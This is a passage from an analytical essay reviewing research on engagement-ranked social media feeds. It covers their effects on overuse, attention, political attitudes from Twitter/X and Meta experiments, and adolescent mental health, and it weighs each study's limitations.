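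These results are compatible with much of the demand account, because people would still do 69% of their current scrolling if they had perfect self-control. Allcott and colleagues put the national cost of the overuse at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the benefit to American users from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The experiment also can't show how much of the overuse is due to ranking. Participants reported similar trouble with food, exercise and saving money, which can occur without an algorithm. Allcott and colleagues call for more research to distinguish features people would rather not have from those they simply enjoy.

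### Students who would pay for everyone to quit

Estimates of benefits in the billions come from asking how much money people would accept to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (*Product market traps in social media*, 2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students that question, and then asked how much they would accept if the other participants at their university left too. Students knew that they might later get a random offer of real money to deactivate, but only if their answers implied that they would accept it.

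The table gives the average payment students wanted for four weeks without each app. A minus sign means they would pay for the four weeks without it.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | $55 | $47 |
| The other participants also get an offer to leave, and some accept | $39 | $37 |
| All participants leave together, current users' answers only | −$24 | −$6 |
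| All participants leave together, nonusers' answers included | −$43 | −$9 |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. As more students join, those who stay away miss more, until joining is better than being left out, even for someone who was happier before the app arrived. In the two-selves model, this would lower W, the value of the user's time away from the platform. Among users who wanted their whole network to quit, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked about map apps, and only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without them.

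This is a serious problem for the demand account. The students wanted $55 to give up TikTok, so their demand was real, but that doesn't mean they were better off because TikTok existed. The trap also resembles drift among the users themselves, since each student has a good reason to join, and together they create a situation that many of them would pay to end.

These results may not generalize widely, partly because college students probably care more than older adults about what their classmates are doing. Opinion was also divided, with 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferring that everyone leave. Only 33% of TikTok users said in the survey that they would rather live in a world without TikTok, so part of the appeal of everyone leaving may have been a shared four-week break. Some of the researchers have since founded a company that organizes collective breaks from social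 media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

The trap result also concerns social media as a whole. A chronological Instagram could make people feel left out too, perhaps more so if it reliably showed them every party they had missed. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that algorithms and notifications may increase the fear of missing out, but they didn't test this.

### Short videos and concentration

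Some critics think that short-video feeds harm people's ability to concentrate in a way that users don't notice while watching. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants and found that people who used short videos more tended to have poorer attention (r = −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response (r = −0.41). A correlation of −0.38 means that short-video use is associated with about 14% of the variation in attention.

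However, Nguyen and colleagues caution that many of the studies measured everything at a single moment and so can't establish causes, as esanum's *TikTok and Co* reports. Short videos may weaken attention, but people with weak attention may also watch more short videos, and stress or poor sleep could lead to both. *From attachment anxiety to short video addiction* explains why weak attention might lead to more watching. People with less control over their attention find it harder to resist opening the app, and then harder to leave a stream of novel videos for work whose rewards come later. If watching also weakens their attention, each problem makes the other worse.

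Combining more studies of this kind makes the correlation more precise but doesn't reveal its cause. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under. Of these, 88% measured participants only once, and all relied on participants' own reports of their use instead of phone logs. The review rated the certainty of the evidence as low in 12 studies and very low in the other 30. Many of the studies also measured addictive use with questionnaires, which often ask whether people struggle to stop. Some of the correlation with poor self-control may therefore come from the questions themselves.

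One study in the review recorded the brain activity of 29 Austrian students and found a weaker attention-related response in those who watched short videos for more than four hours a day. But the students had chosen how much to watch, so the 14 heavy users may have differed from the other 15 before they started using TikTok.

Correlations can mislead here. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to the data from their Facebook and Instagram experiment, the results differed from the experimental effects in unpredictable directions.

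The habit experiment provides better evidence that heavy use harms concentration. People who cut their use reported concentrating better and being less easily distracted. These changes accounted for most of the improvement in well-being, while happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. But participants knew they had cut down and may have expected to concentrate better, and nobody tested their attention directly. The experiment also included web browsers and took place before short videos had spread to most platforms, so the distraction may have come from ranked feeds or just from having a phone within reach.

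## Does ranking change political attitudes?

Researchers have better evidence about how ranking affects political attitudes than about how it affects concentration, because they have randomly assigned tens of thousands of people to different feeds and then asked about their views. The results look contradictory at first. Turning ranking off had almost no effect, but turning it on changed some opinions, as did moving hostile posts up or down.

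### Which politicians Twitter amplified

Ranking can affect political views only if it changes the politics that people see, and on Twitter it changed this a lot. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of them at Twitter, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They measured how much further a group's tweets traveled with ranking:

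amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets / share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

Huszár and colleagues measured how much ranking amplified legislators' tweets in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 100% means that ranking doubled the audience. Ranking amplified all the major parties, some by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Germany was the exception, with no significant difference.

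Individual politicians on the right did not get significantly more amplification than those on the left. A party's amplification can differ from that of its individual politicians because their audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians in a party reach the same 100 people, and ranking doubles each one's audience to 200. If both gain the same 100 new people, the party's audience also doubles. If they gain different people, it triples to 300, although each politician's audience has only doubled.

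Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones in the same country, although many critics believe it favors extremists. Under one set of media bias ratings, ranking amplified partisan American news outlets more than centrist ones, but the pattern was less clear under another set.

These figures are probably too low, because users with the chronological feed still saw tweets that others had found through ranking and shared. Four years after Twitter adopted ranking, its own researchers could measure how much it favored the right but could not explain why, which fits the drift account. But a larger audience is not evidence that ranking changed anyone's political views.

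### Turning ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

Meta and a group of outside academics ran several experiments on attitudes during the 2020 US election. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over what they published. Meta's staff wrote some of the code and helped with the research.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarization did not change significantly.

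The same team removed most reshared posts from another group's Facebook feeds for three months and described the experiment in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*. According to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary by CITAP, a research center at the University of North Carolina, people in this group saw much less political news, clicked on partisan news less often, and knew less about the news, but were no less polarized.

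*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo-chamber theory on 23,377 Facebook users. From late September to late December, Facebook's software demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared a participant's politics.

| Source of the posts people saw | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the user's politics | 53.7% | 36.2% |
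| Has opposing politics | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Nyhan and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. They also tested many subgroups and found none that responded differently.

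The political content people saw changed less than the table suggests, because most posts on Facebook are not about politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, and a little over half of them came from like-minded sources. At that rate, someone who saw 267 posts a day, the average for participants, would see about 10 like-minded political posts, and cutting those by a third would remove three or four. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

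The deactivation experiments described earlier also measured political views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note that leaving Facebook in 2020 seemed to reduce self-reported net votes for Donald Trump, but that the result did not meet the experiment's preset significance threshold. Deactivation before the 2018 midterms reduced political polarization, but neither experiment isolated the effect of ranking.

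### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), a letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for this change. The ranked feed in the study contained less misinformation than usual, so readers might have concluded that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. Beckwith (2024) announced the letter and a response by Guess and colleagues in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*.

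The criticism is good, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference in misinformation between the two feeds. Exposure to untrustworthy news on Facebook fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency measures. If the measures had reduced exposure in the ranked feed by 24% for the full three months, the chronological feed would still have shown about 28% more untrustworthy content than ordinary ranking. This check is rough because the two figures may be based on different definitions of "untrustworthy".

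The emergency measures don't invalidate the results on attitudes either, because Guess and colleagues assigned people to feeds at random and limited the claims in their abstract to the 2020 election. But participants gave up a milder feed than the one Facebook normally ran, so the experiment may understate the effect of leaving the normal feed. The same is true of the other experiments that ran during those months.

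Munger objects more broadly, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, that nobody can repeat these experiments because the platforms have changed too much. Instagram switched to a feed full of recommendations in 2021, after the experiment had ended and two years before the results came out. The results are therefore good evidence about the feeds of late 2020, but weaker for feeds built mostly from strangers' posts.

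### Moving hostile posts on X

The Meta experiments changed broad categories of posts, most of which were harmless. Demoting like-minded sources reduced holiday photos along with political insults, and it lowered the uncivil share of the feed only from 3.15% to 2.81%, a drop of about one post a day. If hostile posts are what polarize people, Nyhan and colleagues barely reduced people's exposure to them.

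Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether feed ranking changes political attitudes. They built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between the parties as X loaded them. The extension then moved these posts up or down the feed without X's help. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the study had 1,256 participants, all in the United States.

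After ten days in the summer of 2024, people who saw fewer hostile posts were less polarized, and people who saw more were more polarized. The effect was about 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth toward each party. For comparison, affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings for months instead of days and found a drop of 1.5 degrees.

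The experiment shows that the position of hostile posts affects polarization. It doesn't show that X's own ranking had made anyone more polarized, because Piccardi and colleagues didn't compare it with an unranked feed. That conclusion also requires evidence that X's ranking promotes hostile posts. The 2023 survey of Twitter users described earlier provides some, since the political tweets in their engagement feeds were more hostile to the other side than those in their chronological feeds. Because this evidence and the evidence on position come from separate studies, the size of the combined effect is unknown.

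### Turning ranking on at X

Most experiments on ranking take a ranked feed away from people who already have one. Gauthier and colleagues also switched some people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest the ranked one.

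This design amounts to two experiments. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 580 turned ranking on and 626 made no change. Of the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed, about half turned it off. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations. On the political questions, positive numbers mean more conservative views or, for the war in Ukraine, views more favorable to the Kremlin.

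| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Objections to the criminal investigations of Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning ranking on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarization, while turning it off had no significant effect on any outcome. If turning it off had fully reversed the effect of turning it on, the combined figure in the last column would be about −0.12. The actual figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so a full reversal is very unlikely.

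An effect of 0.12 SD would move a person from the median opinion to about the 55th percentile, a small shift overall but a large one for seven weeks of scrolling. In the raw answers, people who turned ranking on were 7.4 percentage points more likely to hold anti-Zelensky views and 5.5 points more likely to believe the Trump investigations were unacceptable. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the movement, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

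### Why turning ranking off may not undo its effects

Gauthier and colleagues compared the content of the two feeds to look for an explanation. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. Posts from political activists were also more common in the ranked feed, at 27.3% compared with 21.5%, while posts from news organizations were less common, at 11.3% compared with 26.7%.

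People then began following some of the accounts that ranking had shown them. Among those who turned ranking on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched.

An experiment that turns ranking off can miss an effect that ranking has already had. As an invented example, suppose that people who have never used ranking average 50 on a scale of conservatism, that a few weeks of ranking raises this to 55, and that the accounts they follow in those weeks keep it there. An experiment that turns ranking on would find an effect of 5 points. If researchers instead recruit people who already average 55 and turn ranking off for half of them, both halves will still average 55. This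 correctly measures the effect of turning ranking off as zero, but it doesn't show that ranking never had an effect.

The real data look much like this. Anti-Zelensky sentiment was 33.4% among people who kept the chronological feed, 40.9% among those who turned ranking on, 41.0% among those who kept ranking on and 40.2% among those who turned it off. The match may be partly luck, since people had chosen their original feeds for their own reasons.

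Nyhan and colleagues warned in 2023 that increasing like-minded content might polarize people more than reducing it would depolarize them, and that their experiment could not capture the effects of participants' earlier years of using Facebook.

A few weeks of ranking on X changed whom people followed, which also weakens the demand account's claim that YouTube subscriptions are evidence of what viewers already wanted.

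However, nobody in the experiment turned ranking on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues compared two groups of people to infer that its effects last. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey missed, such as how much they like to control what they see.

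The role of followed accounts is also less certain than the change in opinions. Only 556 of the people who started with the chronological feed provided data on whom they followed, and the rise in following conservative accounts was about half as large as the rise in anti-Zelensky sentiment. Much of the change in opinion probably came directly from reading the ranked feed for seven weeks. The change might have lasted without any new follows, because people tend to keep opinions they have formed.

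The main result comes from only 1,206 people, so the range of plausible effects is wide, from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. It also relies on survey answers, including most participants' own reports of whether they had stuck to their assigned feed. Of those who reported, 85% said they mostly had. People who ignored the assignment would make the measured effect smaller, so noncompliance is not a reason to doubt that there was an effect.

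Asymmetry also can't explain all of the Meta experiments' null results. Affective polarization on X stayed the same whether people turned ranking on or off. The X experiment is therefore a reason to distrust the earlier null results on political opinions, but its polarization result matches that of the Meta experiments. Feelings about the parties may be too settled to move in seven weeks unless someone deliberately changes the supply of hostile posts, as in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues.

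Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 can't fully explain why X's ranking favored conservative posts, because Twitter's ranking already favored the right in most of the countries that Huszár and colleagues studied in 2020. A supporter of the chosen-design account might still suspect him of tilting the feed to the right, and Gauthier and colleagues say that effects like theirs depend partly on a platform owner's preferences. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi read the shift as a by-product of competition for attention, in which X promoted whatever was engaging. He thought that engaging content happened to be more conservative in the United States in 2023, and that the direction could differ in another country. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly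 five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. This fits the drift account, but the experiment didn't test why X's ranking favored conservative posts.

### Feedback between ranking and extreme content

Like other A/B tests, all of these experiments miss any effect that reaches both groups, such as harsher posts from politicians and publishers. Milli and colleagues made this point about the chronological-feed experiment. The same problem arises when users' reactions change what the software shows to the next user.

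D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, got around part of this problem by building small separate rankings, each with its own users. Participants saw ten articles about the same event, labeled by political leaning, chose one to read, and said whether they would like or share it. Their choices changed the order of the list for later participants.

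In a first experiment, 432 Americans saw lists of articles in random order. They clicked slightly more on articles near the top and preferred articles that matched their own politics. Those on the far left and far right said they would like or share about half of what they read, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

The second experiment, with 1,534 people, compared two kinds of ranking. One counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other gave left, center and right readers separate lists and added 100 points for each like or share, on top of 1 point for the click. Suppose readers click on a moderate article 20 times and like it after 30% of those clicks, and click on an extreme one 16 times and like it after 50%. The moderate article ranks higher on clicks alone, by 20 to 16, but the bonus puts the extreme one ahead by 816 to 620. The extreme article then moves up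 the list, where more of the moderate readers see it and some click on it.

In the real lists, far-right articles had an average position of 7.7 out of 10 when the ranking counted only clicks. On the right-leaning readers' own list, they rose to 3.2, while centrist articles fell from 2.4 to 5.5. Left- and right-leaning readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, but readers in the center showed no significant change.

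Fraxanet and colleagues had proposed this mechanism to explain the aftermath of Facebook's 2018 change, and the experiment shows that it can work with real people. But the experiment introduced separate lists and a bonus for likes at the same time. Separate lists would favor each side's own articles even without the bonus, and in D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations they increased polarization more than the bonus did. The experiment also had only three separate lists for each topic and type of ranking, too few for a significance test that treats each list as one case. The tests that found significant differences treated clicks, or blocks of clicks, on the same list as separate evidence. The experiment recorded which articles people chose to read but did not measure whether their beliefs changed.

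William Brady and colleagues tested engagement ranking on Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*, 2026). One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to posts by politically extreme users. The engagement feed amplified toxic posts and posts full of moral outrage. The feed that gave less weight to extreme users reduced this amplification without making people enjoy Bluesky less.

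Brady and colleagues were mainly interested in what people believe about others. According to a summary of their paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, they argue that engagement ranking makes political talk seem more hostile than it normally is, so people overestimate how much the two parties dislike each other. People could make this mistake without becoming more hostile themselves, and a survey of their own attitudes would then miss it. If they adjusted their behavior to what they thought was normal, the mistake could spread to people whose feeds had never changed. An experiment with 2,000 users is too small to show whether this happens, because it gives the people writing the posts almost no reason to change what they write.

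## Has engagement ranking harmed adolescents?

Most of the experiments on feeds and politics studied adults, but much of the public anger about ranked feeds concerns teenagers. Critics who say that algorithms have damaged a generation are making three claims: that adolescents' mental health got worse, that social media contributed, and that engagement ranking in particular did. Good evidence supports the first claim, at least in the United States. Researchers have argued for years about the part social media played, and very few have studied ranking.

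### The decline and its timing

In the US government's survey of high-school students, the share reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% to 57% among girls and from 21% to 29% among boys between 2011 and 2021. Suicides among young Americans also became more common. Teenagers may have become more willing to admit to distress in surveys, but that can't explain the rise in suicides.

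The timing makes it harder to blame ranking for the decline in adolescent mental health. The decline was under way by about 2012, but Instagram's feed was chronological until 2016, and TikTok didn't launch outside China until 2017. Facebook and YouTube already ranked content in 2012, so ranking may have contributed from the start, and it may have made things worse later. However, the share of girls reporting persistent sadness fell slightly between 2021 and 2023, to 53%, while Instagram was filling its feed with recommended posts from strangers. The end of the pandemic could account for that fall, so it doesn't rule out harm from ranking.

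### The case against social media

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge blame smartphones and social media in general. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that teenagers moved their social lives onto phones between about 2010 and 2015, and that this cut into their sleep and their time with friends, broke up their attention, and made some of them compulsive users. He thinks girls suffered more because they spent more time on visual platforms, where they compared themselves with others.

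Twenge's studies of American adolescents, the largest with 1.1 million participants, found that well-being fell (cited in Walsh, Regan and colleagues, 2024). Haidt and Twenge point out that the decline followed the spread of smartphones, that heavy users report worse mental health than light users, and that girls fared worse than boys. Twenge, Haidt and others also found that loneliness at school rose in 36 of 37 countries between 2012 and 2018. Haidt and Twenge argue that explanations specific to the United States, such as school shootings, can't account for a change in so many places at once.

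The Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. The children reported spending an average of 4.3 hours a day on social media, about a quarter of their waking time.

Haidt also thinks that studies of individuals miss much of the harm. If a girl quits Instagram alone, her friends still arrange their social lives there, so she may feel worse even if the whole group would be better off without it. The college students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok were in a similar position.

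### The skeptics' case

The psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski think these trends and correlations can't support such a large conclusion. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Researchers can analyze data like these in thousands of defensible ways, so they ran a very large number of analyses instead of choosing one. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and that its association with well-being was only slightly more negative than that of regularly eating potatoes.

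Twenge and Haidt replied that "digital technology" included television and that the analysis averaged boys and girls together. The correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls is considerably larger. This is a good reply to the potato comparison, but a larger correlation doesn't show which causes which.

Reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature*, Odgers wrote that when studies find associations over time, they suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. She worries that blaming phones distracts people from other causes of distress. The international evidence is also less uniform than the loneliness figures suggest. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre compared Facebook's spread with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread psychological harm, though their data covered adults as well as older teenagers.

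A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) and came closer to the skeptics' view. It concluded that the research did not show that social media was changing the health of adolescents as a whole. It did describe several ways social media could hurt some teenagers, such as through unhealthy comparisons and lost sleep, and benefit others, including gay and transgender teenagers who lack support offline. The committee did not find that social media is safe. Most of the studies had measured people only once, which is a poor way to detect harm or rule it out.

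### Following the same teenagers over time

If a girl who uses Instagram for five hours a day feels worse than one who uses it for one hour, Instagram may not be the reason, because the girls also differ in other ways. Some researchers avoid much of this problem by comparing each teenager with herself. They test whether she feels worse after a year in which she used social media more than usual. Her family background and temperament stay much the same, so they are unlikely to explain any change.

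Orben, Przybylski and Tobias Dienlin (2019) followed 12,672 British children aged 10 to 15. More social media use predicted lower life satisfaction later, and lower life satisfaction predicted more use later, but both effects were tiny. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use rose above his or her own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, by 0.07 to 0.09 on a standardized scale. Rises in symptoms did not predict more use, which counts against Odgers' explanation that symptoms lead to more use. But a study of about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester found that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression.

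These results conflict about direction, but all of them show a small or absent average effect from one year to the next. They can't establish the cause, because a child whose classmates start bullying her might both go online more and become depressed. Annual surveys would also miss an effect that lasted only a few days.

### Facebook's spread across colleges

The best-known evidence that social media harmed a whole community comes from Facebook's first two and a half years, when it opened to one group of American colleges after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the opening dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health. It compares the change in students' health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not have it yet. If, for example, depression rose from 25% to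 28% at the colleges with Facebook and from 20% to 21% at the others, the method would attribute the extra 2 percentage points to Facebook.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every 100. The effect was stronger in students who lived off campus and so were more likely to miss social events. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their classmates drank. Both findings suggest that students felt worse because they were comparing their lives with other people's.

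The method assumes that mental health at all the colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts this, because the first colleges to get Facebook were places like Harvard and the last included many community colleges. Students at the first colleges already had worse mental health, and the gap was about as large as the effect that Braghieri and colleagues found. In the example above, suppose that depression rose by 12% everywhere for reasons unrelated to Facebook, from 25% to 28% at one group of colleges and from 20% to 22.4% at the other. The method would wrongly attribute the 0.6-point difference between these increases to Facebook.

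Without the earliest colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD and is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and colleagues replied that these colleges had the longest exposure and more students at high risk, so leaving them out could make the effect look too small. Eckles, who used to work for Facebook, still considers the study more promising than most in the field. The study is still decent evidence that social media can harm young adults.

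But it isn't evidence about engagement ranking, because Facebook had no feed at the time. If anything, it suggests that unfavorable comparison with peers, the harm Haidt stresses for girls, can happen without an algorithm.

### Trials that cut use

Randomized trials avoid the problem of comparing dissimilar colleges. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten trials with 1,491 participants and found that using social media less, or not at all, reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations, with a wide plausible range of 0.10 to 0.41.

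That is about four times the benefit of quitting Facebook in the much larger 2020 deactivation experiment. The comparison is rough because that experiment did not measure depression alone. Participants in all such trials know they have cut down and may expect to feel better, so part of the 0.25 probably comes from that expectation.

One result of the deactivation experiment fits Haidt's worry about girls, although all the participants were adults. Allcott and colleagues found that quitting Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, more than twice as much as among older women or men. They had not planned this comparison. But quitting Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people, which would not follow from a theory about youth.

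Other trials with young adults have been less encouraging. ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026) reports on four studies that tested limits of 30 or 60 minutes a day, among other approaches. None meaningfully improved well-being. Most participants didn't keep to the limits, so the studies are better evidence about the effect of advising people to cut down than about the effect of cutting down. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reported that depressive symptoms fell by 24.8% after a week's break. But it was a cohort study, not a randomized trial, and some people would have felt better after a week anyway.

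Few trials have included anyone under 18, according to *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the plan for a new trial. In a British pilot, 309 households with teenagers aged 13 to 17 spent a month with a time limit, a night curfew or some apps removed. ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reported that the teenagers described better sleep and concentration. The research was qualitative, so it can't show how large the benefits were or how much of them came from the teenagers expecting to benefit.

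Better evidence may arrive soon. Orben is co-leading a trial in Bradford, England, that puts a daily limit on social media for thousands of pupils. According to its registration, *The IRL Trial*, the pupils are aged 12 to 15 and the main outcome is anxiety. The trial randomizes groups of pupils instead of individuals, which partly answers Haidt's objection about quitting alone. The research program running the trial, Born in Bradford, expects to finish collecting data before Christmas 2026.

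### How a small average could hide serious harm

As with extreme videos on YouTube, a tiny average effect could hide serious harm to a minority. Take the skeptics' figure of 0.4% and suppose, for the sake of argument, that all of it is harm from heavy use. Explaining 0.4% of the variation means a correlation (r) of 0.063, the square root of 0.004. If half of all teenagers are heavy users and half are light users, the gap between the two groups' averages is

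2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.127 SD

Every heavy user might be worse off by 0.127 SD, which few would notice, or about one in eight might be worse off by a full SD while the rest are unharmed. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 heavy users, assuming that distress follows a bell curve and that "severe" means a level only 2% would reach without social media.

| | No harm | Small harm to everyone | Large harm to one in eight |
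|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0 | 0.127 SD | 0.127 SD |
| Users worse off by a full SD | 0 | 0 | 127 |
| Severe cases | 20 | 27 | 36 |

A study that reports only averages can't distinguish between the last two columns. A large randomized trial could, because concentrated harm would produce more severe cases and make outcomes about 5% more spread out. Researchers could also name a vulnerable group in advance, such as girls with a history of depression, and check whether cutting use helps that group several times as much as it helps others.

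Evidence is mixed on whether some people are affected more than others. Braghieri and colleagues found the strongest effects in students whose age, sex and other fixed traits put them at the highest risk of mental illness. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in effects between people who started out feeling bad and those who started out feeling good. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 adolescents in the Netherlands six times a day for a week. After scrolling without posting, 46% tended to feel better and 10% (only about six teenagers) tended to feel worse.

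Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, holds a view close to the last column of the table. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes her as saying that a small number of people can't stop using social media even though it seriously impairs their lives. She thinks "addiction" may be the right word for them but not for the vast majority of users. Techdirt strongly opposes the lawsuits against the platforms, but Nesi thinks this narrower claim strengthens the case for holding them accountable.

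### Studies that change the feed

None of these studies isolates the effect of engagement ranking. That would require keeping people on the same app and changing only their feed. Very few experiments have done this while measuring mental health, and no published one appears to have done it with adolescents.

Two experiments on short-video apps come closest to answering this question. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, studied 612 people in the European Union, where TikTok users can turn personalization off. Two weeks without it significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a four-week experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. People who turned off personalization used the app less afterward and reported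 working or studying more efficiently. Those who stopped using Douyin altogether reported worse mental health. The study's registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, states that participants came from the general population and from universities.

Both results suggest that personalization makes short videos harder to stop watching. They are weak evidence that personalization does no other harm, since two weeks is short and neither study focused on adolescents. Turning off personalization also doesn't remove engagement ranking, because an app can still show everyone the most popular videos.

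Changing what adults see has not reliably made them feel better either. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being from their five alternative rankings. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid toxic posts from some of their 664 desktop users for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 SD, and loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. Hiding a similar share of harmless posts had no effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think users lost touch with what their friends and political allies were arguing about. This is one fairly small study, but it gives reason to doubt that a ranking that promotes angry posts necessarily makes its readers depressed.

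Autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications have been studied even less. Monge Roffarello and De Luca changed the first two on TikTok, but their *Am I in Control?* (2026) was a preliminary study of how much control users felt they had. Laboratory experiments have shown that hearing a notification makes people worse at demanding tasks, but this is evidence about attention, not depression. The best experiment on adolescents is the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting social media habits* (2025), in which small interruptions cut social media activity by 31% to 36% among 269 people aged 13 to 17. Those with low self-control were among the most affected. Design can therefore strongly influence how much teenagers use these apps, but the experiment's main results are about use rather than mental health.

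What ranking shows to teenagers who are already unwell is more worrying. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok, found that engaging with mental health videos quickly filled the feed with more of them. Searching for help at the start brought more supportive videos, but the feed still included material about suicide and self-harm. Avoiding such videos greatly reduced their number, though not to zero. Engagement would be a particularly bad proxy here, because the depression that makes a self-harm video dangerous to a teenager may also lead her to watch it to the end.

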